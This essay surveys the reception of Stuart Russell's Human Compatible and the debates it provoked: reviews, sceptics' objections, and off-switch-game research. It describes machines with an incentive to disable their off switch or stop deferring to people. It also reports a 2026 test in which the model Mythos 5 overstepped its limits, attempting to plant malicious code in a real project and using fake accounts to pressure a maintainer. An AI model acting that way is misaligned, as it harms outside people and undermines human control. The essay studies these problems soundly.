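# How Stuart Russell's Human Compatible was reviewed and what it influenced

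## The book, its press reviews and the comparison with Bostrom's Superintelligence

*Human Compatible*, by Stuart Russell, is a book for general readers about keeping control of machines that are more capable than people. Viking published it in the United States, and Allen Lane in Britain, on 8 October 2019. Russell is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, where he leads the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI), a research group founded in 2016. He and Peter Norvig wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's leading textbook, which more than 1,300 universities use. Reviewers emphasized his standing in the field because most earlier warnings like his had come from people outside AI research.

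### The argument

Russell starts from his field's definition of success. Researchers have always called a machine intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve its objectives. A machine has no objectives of its own, so people supply them. Russell calls this the standard model and finds the same scheme in control theory, economics, operations research and statistics. The model works while machines are weak, because people who have set the wrong objective can reset the machine and try again. On the *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), made by the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from powerful technologies, he compared making the same mistake with a machine cleverer than us to playing a chess match against it, which humanity would lose.

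Russell illustrates the problem in the book with the old story of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then could not eat. He also uses the tales in which someone gets three wishes and spends the third undoing the first two. He then compares us with gorillas. People have pursued their own ends largely at the gorillas' expense, and Russell wants nobody to build machines that would put us in the gorillas' position.

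Russell's remedy rests on three principles, which are meant to guide the people who design machines, not to be written into the code. A machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences as fully as possible. It should start out uncertain what those preferences are. Its ultimate source of information about them should be human behaviour. Russell uses "preferences" to cover everything a person might care about, however far in the future, and "behaviour" to cover any choice a person makes.

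The mathematical form of the idea is the assistance game, in which a person and a machine both pursue the person's goal, but only the person knows what it is. On the podcast, Russell gave the example of someone who stops at a petrol station in the desert and asks a robot for coffee. The station has none, and the nearest town is 250 miles away. A robot built on the standard model, with coffee as its only goal, would leave and return ten days later with a cup. In an assistance game, the robot treats the request as only partial evidence of what the person wants, so it asks whether tea would do. The same uncertainty gives it a reason to let the person switch it off, because someone who reaches for the switch has probably seen it doing something they dislike. Russell wrote that such machines will "necessarily defer to humans", and researchers have argued since then about whether they necessarily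 would.

### The readers Russell had in mind

In his preface, Russell says that he wrote for a general audience and also hopes to convince AI specialists "to rethink their fundamental assumptions". On the podcast, he said he wanted to tell AI researchers that the first phase of their field should end, because the standard model is unsafe for more capable machines. He wanted the public and people interested in policy to understand what AI is, instead of thinking of it as "magic juice that triples the value of your startup company".

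The host, Lucas Perry, suggested a third audience, saying the book was also a call to economists, sociologists and moral philosophers to join the work. Russell said that was "basically right" and explained why he needed them. A machine that learns what people want from what they do has to allow for their limitations, which is a problem for psychologists. For example, Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to the program AlphaGo in 2016, played losing moves, and a machine that assumed he was perfectly rational would have to conclude that he wanted to lose. A machine acting for many people also has to decide how to weigh their preferences against each other, which social scientists and philosophers have been arguing about for centuries.

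There are at least three ways to judge whether the book succeeded, and they need different evidence. Press reviews are mostly evidence about lay readers, and very weak evidence about whether AI researchers changed what they build.

### What the press praised and faulted

Nearly every reviewer liked the writing. Richard Waters, in the *Financial Times*, admired Russell's "bracing intellectual rigour" and thought his dry humour kept the book accessible to lay readers. Matthew Hutson, in the *Wall Street Journal*, also singled out the jokes for praise. Ian Sample, in the *Guardian*, endorsed the argument as well, calling the book convincing and the most important on AI that year. Steven Poole (2019), in his *Spectator* review *Could AI enslave humanity before it destroys it entirely?*, attributed the quality of the reasoning to Russell's reading in literature and philosophy, which he thought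 unusual for a computer scientist.

Reviewers disagreed about how difficult the book is. The anonymous reviewer for *Kirkus Reviews* thought that Russell "largely succeeds" with non-specialists, though some would struggle with his more detailed explanations, and was glad that the most technical material was in appendices. Kanta Dihal (2020), in *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?*, a review for *Physics Today*, rated the book among the clearest explanations of AI's basic concepts and thought that readers without a degree in the subject could follow it. In the *Sunday Times*, James McConnachie called it "fascinating and significant" but "not quite the popular book that AI urgently needs", because he found its technical parts too difficult and its philosophical ones too easy.

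McConnachie's complaint is the most useful of these because it concerns two of the book's intended audiences. General readers who find the technical chapters too hard will stop before they reach the remedy in the last third of the book, and moral philosophers who find the philosophy too easy will have less reason to take up Russell's invitation. No other newspaper or magazine reviewer made the point about philosophy so directly, but Mark Vernon, a psychotherapist and writer, came near it in his *Church Times* review, also titled *Human Compatible* (2019). Vernon praised Russell for writing clearly and without hype, but said the book lacked an account of being human. Russell says that people will need to become more skilful at "the art of life itself", and Vernon could find little sense of what that would involve. He feared that people who depend on machines will forget that art.

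Russell uses the name enfeeblement for much the same worry, that people will hand the running of civilisation to machines and stop learning how it works. In a *Times Higher Education* review also titled *Human Compatible*, John Gilbey (2019), who teaches computer science at Aberystwyth University, was more generous than Vernon about Russell's discussion of enfeeblement in the concluding chapter. Gilbey noted that Russell cites E. M. Forster's 1909 story *The Machine Stops*, about a people wholly dependent on their machine, and that he thinks the cure is likely to be cultural rather than technical. Gilbey counted that as a contribution to the debate. On the podcast, Russell admitted that the cure would take a cultural process whose workings he did not yet understand.

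The reviewers had less to say about Russell's remedy. Jim Hahn's review in *Library Journal* does not mention it. Poole, apologizing for simplifying, reduced it to giving machines no goals, although Russell's first principle gives them one. Vernon doubted that it was humanly possible, because people find it hard to live with open-ended aims and those rich enough to build AI usually know exactly what they want. The first objection fails because Russell puts the uncertainty in the machine and doesn't ask people to live with more of it than they already do. The second raises a fair question about who would choose to build such machines. Gilbey called Russell's vision "far from a road map" and expected the work to remain hard far into the future. David Leslie in *Nature* and Melanie Mitchell in the *New York Times*, the two reviewers who rejected the argument that AI is dangerous outright, also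 engaged with that argument most closely.

The publisher's praise should be considered separately because it was chosen to sell copies. On its page for the *Human Compatible* audiobook, Penguin quotes the psychologist and Nobel laureate Daniel Kahneman, who called the book "the most important book I have read in quite some time". Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for deep learning, called it essential reading. Judea Pearl, another Turing Award winner, wrote that it had made him "a convert to Russell's concerns". Pearl's quote is the strongest evidence of the three because he is an AI researcher reporting that he changed his mind, which is what Russell hoped for from his colleagues, though it is still only one sentence on a sales page. The same page quotes McConnachie's words "Fascinating and significant" but omits his complaint.

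*Human Compatible* was also one of sixteen titles on the 2019 longlist for the business book prize that the *Financial Times* awards with the consultancy McKinsey (The Bookseller, 2019). The *Financial Times* announced the longlist in August, two months before the book was published, so it reflects the organisers' opinion rather than the public's response. About 22,800 members of Goodreads, a site where people log their reading, have marked the book as one they want to read, which is a rough measure of interest among ordinary readers. It doesn't show how many people finished the book or how its readership compares with that of Bostrom's.

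### Beside Superintelligence and Life 3.0

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, published *Superintelligence* in July 2014. The title is the usual word for a machine much more capable than people in practically all fields, and Poole credits Bostrom with popularising the modern version of the problem. Russell's worry predates the book. By his own account he became convinced in 2013, and that November he tried out his ideas on a mostly retired, non-scientific audience at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in London. He asked them to imagine humanity being told that a superior alien civilisation would arrive in thirty to fifty years. In a later talk he turned this into an exchange of emails, in which humanity replied with an out-of-office message.

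The blogger Scott Alexander made the fullest comparison of the two books in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*. Alexander had been writing about AI risk for years and was not a neutral judge; Russell closes his chapter on the sceptics with a quotation from him. He valued *Human Compatible* first as an "artifact", meaning proof that top scientists now thought the subject deserved a book. *Superintelligence* had served that purpose since 2014, but Alexander thought a book by a leading computer scientist served it better than one by a philosopher.

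Alexander saw a larger difference in tone. He called *Superintelligence* "unabashedly a weird book". Bostrom asked what would happen if an AI destroyed humanity so that nobody could turn it off, or froze everyone because freezing did not count as killing, or turned the whole Earth into computing hardware. Russell's recurring characters are Robbie, a household robot, and his owner Harriet, who wants shopping done and appointments booked. Alexander could imagine his mother reading *Human Compatible* and nodding along without being startled. On rereading, he found that it contains all the strange material, but Russell builds up to it from Facebook and self-driving cars. Russell argues that today's systems do what people literally ask for and miss what they want, and that a far more capable system would have the same fault. Dihal also found Russell's approach more practical and down-to-earth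 than its predecessors'.

Alexander also held that Russell was arguing for "a much weaker proposition" than the ones Bostrom concentrated on. Russell needs to establish only that technology will keep advancing, that machines will at some point become smarter than people, and that this might be worth worrying about. His argument does not depend on swarms of microscopic robots or on a fast takeoff, in which a machine goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it before anyone can respond. This weaker claim is very hard to reject, and Alexander thought its opponents had to go to great lengths to do so.

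That is right about the premises, but it understates the rest of the book. The stakes in *Human Compatible* are as high as in *Superintelligence*. Russell writes in his preface that the arrival of much greater intelligence might be the last event in human history. He also wants researchers to "tear out and replace part of the foundations" of their field, which does not follow from the modest claim that Alexander found hard to dispute. A reader could grant that machines will one day outthink people and still doubt that fixed objectives are the main source of danger, or that uncertainty about preferences is the solution.

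Reviewers came away with different ideas of when superhuman AI might arrive. Poole reported a guess of around 80 years, and Vernon wrote that superhuman machines were unlikely this century. Dihal retold Russell's story of saying, off the record at a World Economic Forum meeting, that they might come within his children's lifetime, then finding the remark in the *Daily Telegraph* less than two hours later beside pictures of Terminator robots. In the opening chapter Russell says that several breakthroughs have to come first and that success in the next few years is "quite unlikely", but he warns against relying on that. His case for starting early depends on nobody knowing the date. He gives the example of the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in September 1933. Leo Szilard read the report over breakfast the next day, went for a walk and conceived the nuclear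 chain reaction.

Alexander had one serious reservation, about the chapter on present-day misuse of AI. In Library Journal, Hahn had called this chapter the "keystone" of the book because he saw autonomous weapons, surveillance and automation as signs of worse to come. Alexander thought the chapter relied on popular alarms that the evidence did not support to make the later argument easier to accept. He wrote that deepfakes had done little of the damage newspapers predicted in the couple of years they had existed, and that recent studies had not found that YouTube's recommendations tended to radicalise viewers. He granted that careful readers would notice Russell's qualifications, but he feared that others would miss them and that people who warn about advanced AI would lose credibility if the smaller warnings proved wrong. Russell's first chapter gives Alexander some grounds for this criticism,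 since it lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences of algorithms that maximise clicks, with only a passing allowance for "a helping hand from some humans".

Future of Life Institute interviewer Lucas Perry put the question of comparison to Russell himself, and included *Life 3.0* (2017), by the physicist Max Tegmark. Russell gave two main differences. He thought that both earlier books were easier to get something out of for people who already understood AI, so he had set out to explain the field, and above all what its researchers mean by intelligence. And he was proposing a solution, where *Superintelligence* did "such a good job of convincing you that things can go South" that a reader might almost despair. *Life 3.0* he found more cheerful, and good at making readers ask what future they want. (Dihal remembered it quite differently, as mostly a catalogue of ways in which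 a superintelligence might be horrible to us.)

The second difference has only a limited claim to novelty. Russell acknowledged that Bostrom had touched on the idea of a machine uncertain about values, under another name and with a slightly different meaning. He also said that his group at Berkeley had worked for a little over 20 years on inverse reinforcement learning, the technique of inferring people's goals from their behavior, and that nobody had invented it for this purpose. He had added the coupled system of a person who has the preferences and a machine that tries to satisfy them without knowing what they are. Alexander saw the progress since 2014 in similar terms, with Bostrom ending by explaining why people needed to work on control and why it would be hard, and Russell reporting what his laboratory had done about it.

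Russell described this on the podcast as a solution to "at least one of the big failure modes of AI". Even if researchers learned to build machines that provably stay under control, he said, someone would still have to make sure that nobody built any other kind. He compared that task to the fight against malicious software, which he thought the world was losing.

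## The dispute over whether the danger is real

Russell's remedy matters only if machines could escape control, and several well-qualified readers doubted that they could. He had expected such doubts, and one chapter of the book, which Scott Alexander praised, replies to sceptics. *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an October 2019 article adapted from that chapter, begins with arguments that Russell thought hardly merited refutation and that were weaker than those of his most serious critics. One was that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world. He suspected that AI researchers who called superhuman AI impossible were uniting to defend their field against what they saw as an attack.

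### Whether intelligence brings common sense

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at Portland State University, criticized one of Russell's examples in *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*, an October 2019 essay for the *New York Times*. Russell had asked what would happen if a superintelligent climate control system, told to restore carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels, decided to reduce the human population to zero. Mitchell thought such a machine made no sense, because it was supposed to have all the flexibility of human thought and the speed and precision of a computer, yet lack common sense.

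Mitchell held that intelligence can't be separated from goals in this way. In people, emotions, desires and a sense of self are bound up with reasoning, and even the biases that look like defects may be part of what makes us generally intelligent. A machine with this kind of intelligence would develop its goals by living in human society, so nobody would "insert" them, and its "common sense, values and social judgment" would restrain how it pursued them. She admitted that she could not prove this.

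David Leslie, an ethics fellow at the Alan Turing Institute, made the same complaint in his *Nature* review, *Raging robots, hapless humans* (2019). Russell had imagined a machine that suffocates humanity to make the oceans less acidic, and Leslie struggled to see how such a machine was intelligent. He was also unconvinced that a "second intelligent species" would ever arrive.

Mitchell's essay came out three weeks after the book, but the book had already answered a similar argument from the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Brooks said that any program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its goals would understand the trouble it was causing. Russell replied that it might understand perfectly well, but if people leave something they value out of the machine's goal, then damage to that thing is "none of its concern". He took the principle from David Hume by way of Bostrom, whose orthogonality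 thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. For example, improving a self-driving car won't make it start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17.

This shows that the idea of a brilliant machine with an absurd goal is not contradictory. It is a weaker reply to Mitchell, whose claim was about how minds develop. Mitchell denied that a generally intelligent machine could simply be given a goal from outside, the way a passenger types a destination into a car.

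The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker put the objection more harshly in a debate on the Future of Life Institute podcast, *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020). He called the disaster scenarios "self-refuting" because they require designers foolish enough to give a system control of the planet's infrastructure without testing it, and a supposedly intelligent system foolish enough to pursue one goal regardless of everything else. He contrasted such a system with a car, which has brakes and a catalytic converter as well as an engine.

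Russell answered that the number of goals makes no difference, because all of a machine's goals combine into a single ranking of possible futures, and that ranking will leave things out. Nobody puts the colour of the sky on a list of human values, because nobody is proposing to change it, but many people would mind if it turned orange with pink stripes. A powerful optimiser will typically push whatever the list omits to an extreme, because this gains it a little more of what the list includes. Russell challenged Pinker to write out the correct objective and let others look for the flaw.

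Russell also conceded, as readers of his preface might not expect, that he did not find it "particularly plausible" that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. He expected early warnings, and strong restrictions on further development if nobody could fix the problem. He compared himself to a nuclear engineer who points out how a popular reactor design could fail. Pinker replied that discussing how the human species might end is not ordinary engineering, and that Russell's examples were too silly to help anyone build a safe system.

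### The coffee robot

*Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), a *Scientific American* article by Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador, attacked a different part of the argument. LeCun was then Facebook's chief AI scientist and had shared the Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio. He and Zador thought people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two came together in human evolution. Intelligence, they wrote, "does not generate the drive for domination, any more than horns do". They pointed out that female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males fight over mates, so dominance seemed to depend more on testosterone than on intelligence. They also argued that AI systems never went through natural selection and have no survival instinct unless someone builds one in.

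LeCun posted the article on Facebook, and Ben Pace collected the long argument that followed in the comments as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019). An early commenter objected that power and survival are instrumental goals, useful for almost anything a machine might be trying to do. Russell then offered what he called "a simple mathematical observation".

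His example is a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of an agent that takes a series of actions to collect rewards. A robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person might switch it off on the way, but the robot can press a button that disables the person first. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the person would switch the robot off with probability *p*. The robot's expected reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it. Pressing is therefore the better choice for any *p* above zero, even though nobody programmed the robot with hatred, ambition or a wish to live.

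Zador disputed the assumption that the robot risks nothing by pressing. People might retaliate, or build protector robots at least as well armed as the coffee robot. If those risks amount to a penalty of *c*, the robot should press only when *p* is greater than *c*. He added that a robot so powerful that it had nothing to fear would have countless gentler options, such as putting a force field around its off switch. This did not reassure Russell, who wants to prevent machines that nobody can ever switch off.

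LeCun replied that the robot would have no reason to protect itself once it had delivered the coffee. He said designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended goal with no safeguards, and incompetent not to leave themselves a way to add more later. He also argued that any machine is physically vulnerable, and that a second machine built only to stop the first would beat it, given similar computing power, because specialists beat generalists. He compared Russell's worry to warning that cars without brakes will kill people, which is true, but nobody would build a car without brakes.

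Russell found his best counterexample in LeCun's defence of Facebook. LeCun had mentioned that the company stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had more recently stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell asked why it had stopped. He said the objective must have been wrong, and Facebook had put it into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun called the episode unremarkable, saying that companies and governments constantly correct their incentives when bad effects appear. He proposed as common ground that nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed objective, so people must be able to change objectives and must do so when harm appears. He thought they disagreed only about the risk of accidentally building a system that could threaten humanity and could not be corrected.

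Bengio, who moderated much of the thread, suggested that LeCun and Zador would accept a 99.9% chance of fixing the problem and Russell would not. He also gave a reason to doubt LeCun's confidence that mistakes can be corrected. As systems and companies grow more powerful, he argued, they get better at exploiting gaps in the rules that govern them, and each mistake does more harm, so there is less time to react.

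Russell's example shows that he was right on the narrow point that a machine can have a reason to resist being switched off without any instinct for survival. LeCun's replies mostly relied on safeguards, which is a different defence from the one in the article. But the example doesn't show how often real machines will face such a choice. That depends on the drawbacks Zador raised and on how people build the machines, and neither side tried to estimate it. LeCun's last defence was that no AI system of 2019 was autonomous in the relevant sense. He wrote that they were arguing about "the sex of angels" until someone had at least the beginnings of a design for such a system.

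Pinker later offered two more counterexamples to the idea that a machine with a goal must protect itself. His iPhone does nothing to stop him dropping it in a toilet, and a bee dies when it stings. The iPhone is irrelevant because it doesn't plan. Russell claimed only that survival is useful when the goal requires it. The bee supports his argument more than Pinker's, because it gives up its life when that serves the goal evolution gave it, the survival of the colony.

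The objection is still current. Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) traces the fear to the idea that machines might have desires, rather than to their intelligence, and asks whether a machine can want anything. Russell meant his coffee robot example to show that the danger doesn't depend on the answer. LeCun remains confident that people will stay in charge. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), an interview about AI in science, he said that even if AI systems become better researchers than we are, "we will still be their boss", because people will decide what the systems work on.

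### Whether present harms matter more

The Next Web's *Why Facebook's AI guru isn't scared of killer robots* (2019) covered the Facebook argument and also cited Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis's book *Rebooting AI*. Marcus and Davis wrote that robots still struggled with doorknobs, and that worrying about superintelligence was like people in the fourteenth century worrying about traffic accidents when better hygiene would have helped them more.

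Dihal's main complaint about *Human Compatible* was that too many people were writing about superintelligence and too few about problems like algorithmic injustice. AI already threatens privacy and physical safety, and the servers behind technologies such as driverless cars use a great deal of electricity. She thought our children were much more likely to end up "rubbing sticks together for fire" after a climate catastrophe or a world war than to meet a superintelligence. She was content for brilliant people to study superintelligence, but only "a few" of them. She also wanted to hear more about AI's benefits, such as better weather forecasts.

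Pinker similarly argued that our "worry budget" should go to climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Russell's reply to him in the Future of Life Institute debate comes closest to answering Dihal. Russell said that scientists developing synthetic biology had spent a lot of time on how to prevent new diseases. He wanted the same for AI, and wasn't asking anyone to stop working on climate change. He also argued that the two sets of problems are connected. Social media algorithms, he said, have learned to manipulate people in order to meet an objective, without knowing that people exist. He borrowed another example from the inventor Danny Hillis, who describes the fossil fuel industry as a kind of machine that maximises profit and has outwitted the rest of humanity. Pinker offered the simpler explanation that people like energy and nobody has made them pay for the damage.

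The social media example shows that badly chosen objectives cause harm today, but it doesn't settle Dihal's question of how many people should work on each problem. Russell never gave a number, and Dihal's comparison of the risks was a judgement not based on any estimate.

### Whether eighty years is too soon to start

The economist Robin Hanson thought the same modest request for a few bright people, which Russell quotes from Scott Alexander, hid a far larger one. In *Russell's Human Compatible* (2020), Hanson quoted Russell's estimate of "say eighty years" to superintelligence, and his confidence that there was some breathing space because several major breakthroughs had to come first. Yet Russell also wants researchers in AI and neighbouring fields to abandon the standard model and build systems that use everything people have ever done to work out what everyone wants. Hanson thought Russell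 had not made "a remotely sufficient case for such a huge ask".

Hanson's main reason was that nobody yet knew what form the machines would take. They might be many small services with narrow jobs, as the engineer Eric Drexler has proposed, and none of them would be able to take over anything. Engineers have nearly always waited for a fairly concrete design before working out how to stop it failing. Hanson compared Russell's warning to telling people in 1500 about nuclear weapons. The best thing they could have done was to build up their general resources and wait.

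In the book, Russell answered people who say the problem is too far off. He argued that if astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on a solution, because nobody could say in advance how long it would take. Andrew Ng, another prominent AI researcher, had compared fear of superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell thought a better comparison was a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

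Hanson quoted the asteroid passage and rejected it. He said astronomers who find an asteroid know roughly what it will do, whereas Russell was warning that some sort of "thing" would "interact" with us in some way. Hanson expected people to know a lot more about it ten years beforehand. This is a fair criticism of the analogy, but waiting would be safe only if that knowledge came ten years ahead and ten years were enough time to respond.

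Hanson also objected to how Russell imagines the dangers. Russell argues that a robot loyal only to its owner would steal or jump queues for her. Hanson replied that if nearly everyone had such a robot, the robots would watch one another, much as people do now. Like LeCun's argument about a second machine, this reply relies on other machines to keep order, and it requires those machines to stay under control themselves, which is the point in dispute.

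### The forecasts against AI in 2026

Mitchell wrote that generally intelligent AI would take "many decades, if not centuries". Russell's guess was not much shorter. He told Pinker in 2020 that most experts expected superintelligence around the middle of the century, and that Chinese researchers expected it sooner. He called himself more conservative, but was "reasonably confident" that it would come by the end of the century.

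In November 2026, Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI, asked in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) whether Anthropic's newest model had reached artificial general intelligence, which he defined as being as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do on a computer. He answered "almost". He wrote that the model still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, but that its faults are no longer simple errors. His definition excludes physical work, dealing with other people and most whole jobs, so it is easier to meet than Mitchell's definition of general intelligence or Russell's of superintelligence.

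There is also evidence on learning something unfamiliar, which is closer to what Mitchell had in mind. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a system can explore new environments and work out what to do in them.

Results on real jobs are less impressive. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on work that the research group Epoch AI does regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. The two best models averaged 65% on the group's marking scheme. The paper gives several reasons why ordinary benchmarks overstate AI's abilities, including that test designers choose tasks that are easy to grade. A follow-up that November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch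 expects of its employees on any task. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

These are serious weaknesses, and some of them look like the poor judgement that Mitchell would expect of machines without general intelligence. But the systems that have them already do much of a researcher's work. After AI failed to automate his job, an Epoch researcher still forecast that it would manage at least some of his tasks by the end of the decade. An estimate of "centuries" now looks indefensible, and "many decades" would be right only if the remaining problems are far harder than the ones researchers have solved since 2019.

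Russell's estimate of eighty years also looks too long. In 2020 he expected machines to understand language, at least in a simplified sense, within the decade, but he thought this would require combining deep learning with older methods based on logic and probability. Without those methods, he said, the field would stall. Pinker thought it already had, because voice assistants offered music players with a camera when people asked for ones without. The main advance instead came from training large networks to predict text, and LeCun says he was surprised that such a simple method worked so well. He has no doubt that machines will one day match people in every domain, but he still thinks this needs "a few conceptual breakthroughs". Russell may yet be right that some breakthroughs are missing, but he underestimated how far the field could get without them.

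A forecast that was too long does little to weaken Russell's argument, which never depended on a date. It weakens Hanson's more, because his case for waiting assumed there was time to wait. The designs are now concrete, so by Hanson's own test it is time to work on preventing their failures. Russell's mistake about language does give Hanson some support, because it suggests that people in 2019 were badly placed to foresee what they would need to make safe.

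### Common sense in a 2026 safety test

The best recent evidence about common sense comes from a test of the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In the worst case, the model instead tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to put pressure on its maintainer. No real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the limits of the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

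To find out why, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation and also asked the model directly about the actions open to it (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, it said that attacking would harm real people. The problem was especially pronounced in Mythos 5, but models from other companies behaved similarly.

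This is awkward for Mitchell, who expected social judgement to come with general intelligence and to restrain how a machine pursued its goals. Mythos 5 could produce the right judgement when asked, but often attacked anyway. Her defenders could reply that current models don't yet have the general intelligence she meant. They could also point out that during the attacks the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated, which is a failure of common sense. Both replies have some force. But if a model's judgement is sound when asked for and fails in the middle of a task, capability and judgement are easier to separate than she supposed.

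Russell's best-known illustrations, King Midas and the 250-mile trip for coffee, don't fit the case well either. In both, the trouble is ignorance of what else people want. Mythos 5 could often say what people would object to, so more information about human preferences might not have stopped it. The same doubt applies to Russell's remedy, since he hoped that uncertainty about those preferences would make machines careful. His reply to Brooks fits the case much better, because there the machine understands the harm and carries on. But Russell explained its indifference by a gap in the objective that people had written down, and nobody writes out a language model's values as a list that others could check for gaps.

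This counts more against LeCun and Zador's article than against Russell, because the model needed no drive to dominate to do something harmful. In a review of other incidents that year, Anthropic described the fault as "a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task". Russell's coffee robot was meant to illustrate that fault, though these attacks were not attempts to avoid being switched off.

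Pinker's answer to all such worries was to "test the living daylights out of any system" before giving it control over anything. The attacks happened during AISI's testing. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as was then its normal practice, and the model lacked the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models. AISI has since stopped enabling internet access by default and tightened its monitoring, the kind of correction LeCun said people would make.

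## The dispute over the solution, and the research that followed

Some of the book's best-informed readers accepted Russell's argument about the danger but doubted his solution. Rohin Shah, then a graduate student at CHAI, devoted an issue of his *Alignment Newsletter* to the book in October 2019. He agreed that the field should give up the standard model but expected safety to take more than giving machines the right objective. In *Thoughts on “Human-Compatible”* (2019), Alex Turner, who had spent the previous two summers at CHAI, admired Russell's account of the danger but did not see how the proposed solution all fitted together. Much of their doubt concerned Russell's claim that a machine unsure of what people want will let them correct it.

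### The off-switch game

The promise rests on a small mathematical model. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, gives a robot three choices. It can act at once, which bypasses human control. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce its plan and wait for a person to allow the action or press the off switch. The robot aims to benefit the person but doesn't know how much the action would benefit her.

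In the book, Russell's example is a robot deciding whether to book its owner an expensive hotel. Suppose, with figures invented for illustration, that the booking is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. If the robot books at once, the average value to her is 6 − 8 = −2. If it defers to her and she never makes a mistake, she allows the booking when it is good and switches the robot off when it is bad, so the average value is 6. She switches the robot off only when that is better for her, so a robot that aims to benefit her has no reason to stop her.

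If she chooses wrongly at rate *e*, she blocks some good bookings and allows some bad ones, so deferring yields 6(1 − *e*) − 8*e*, or 6 − 14*e*. This still beats switching off unless she is wrong more than about 43% of the time. But once the robot has watched her for a while and become 98% sure that the booking is worth +10, acting immediately yields 9.4 and deferring yields 9.8 − 10.2*e*. The robot then stops deferring to anyone who is wrong more than about 4% of the time.

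| The robot's choice | 60% sure of +10 | 98% sure of +10 |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | −2 | 9.4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to someone who never errs | 6 | 9.8 |
| Defer to someone who errs 10% of the time | 4.6 | 8.8 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues knew this, and proved that a robot certain of what a person wants will wait for her decision only if she is perfectly rational. They also noted that ignoring the person is sometimes right, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. Making the robot as uncertain as possible does not solve the problem, because it then cannot tell which actions are worth proposing. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later extended the result to any beliefs the robot might hold and any pattern of human error.

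### When the machine stops deferring

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about dangerous AI since long before Bostrom's book, thought this weakness was fatal. He named it in Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*. Once a machine has learned all it can about what people want, it has no further reason to defer to them. He added that a clever machine would foresee this and could avoid being switched off now, collect the evidence, and act on it later. In the hotel example, a robot that disabled the switch and then found out for certain whether the booking was good would expect a value of 6, the same as if it deferred to a faultless person and more than if it deferred to anyone who ever errs. The off-switch paper concedes in its conclusion that its robot has no source of information except the person's decision about the switch.

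This isn't necessarily bad. If the robot's 98% confidence is justified, overruling an owner who errs 5% of the time leaves her slightly better off (9.4 against 9.29). The harm comes when the confidence is misplaced. In Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), Scott Alexander illustrates this with a machine that is sure people want the universe filled with paperclips in their favourite colour and unsure only about the colour. It asks, learns that the answer is red, and fills the universe with red paperclips.

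*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) had quantified a similar failure. In its example, a robot has a 10% chance of containing a programming error, a plus sign where there should be a minus. One course of action is equally likely to be worth +2 or −50 to the person, and the faulty robot always judges it to be good. The error therefore creates a 5% chance of losing 50, an average loss of 2.5, which outweighs any expected gain. Adding an off switch that the robot can choose to obey doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no reason to obey it. If the designers force the robot to obey the switch, the person can expect to gain 0.9, at least until the robot finds a way around it. Carey concluded that an off switch is needed when everything else has failed, so it should depend on one small part that engineers have checked, not on the robot's beliefs being right.

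Russell answers in the book that a machine should never assign zero probability to any possible preference. It could start with simple guesses about what people want and widen the range whenever those guesses explained people's behaviour badly. Shah thought this might work in principle, but he doubted that the computation would be feasible and did not see how the approach would handle preferences that change. Carey had raised the computational problem two years earlier, arguing that reasoning about every possible world and every possible set of values is intractable, so designers would have to take shortcuts, each of which could contain a mistake.

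Shah replied that both objections matter only if the machine's beliefs about human preferences are wrong. A machine with accurate beliefs and nothing left to learn should already know that people don't like being killed. Serious worry requires believing that nobody can give the machine even a reasonable starting range of possibilities, which Shah called "quite a strong claim". He was also less alarmed than Yudkowsky by a robot that disables its switch in order to learn. Such a robot might do nothing until it had worked out why someone wanted to stop it, which he thought "hardly a catastrophic outcome".

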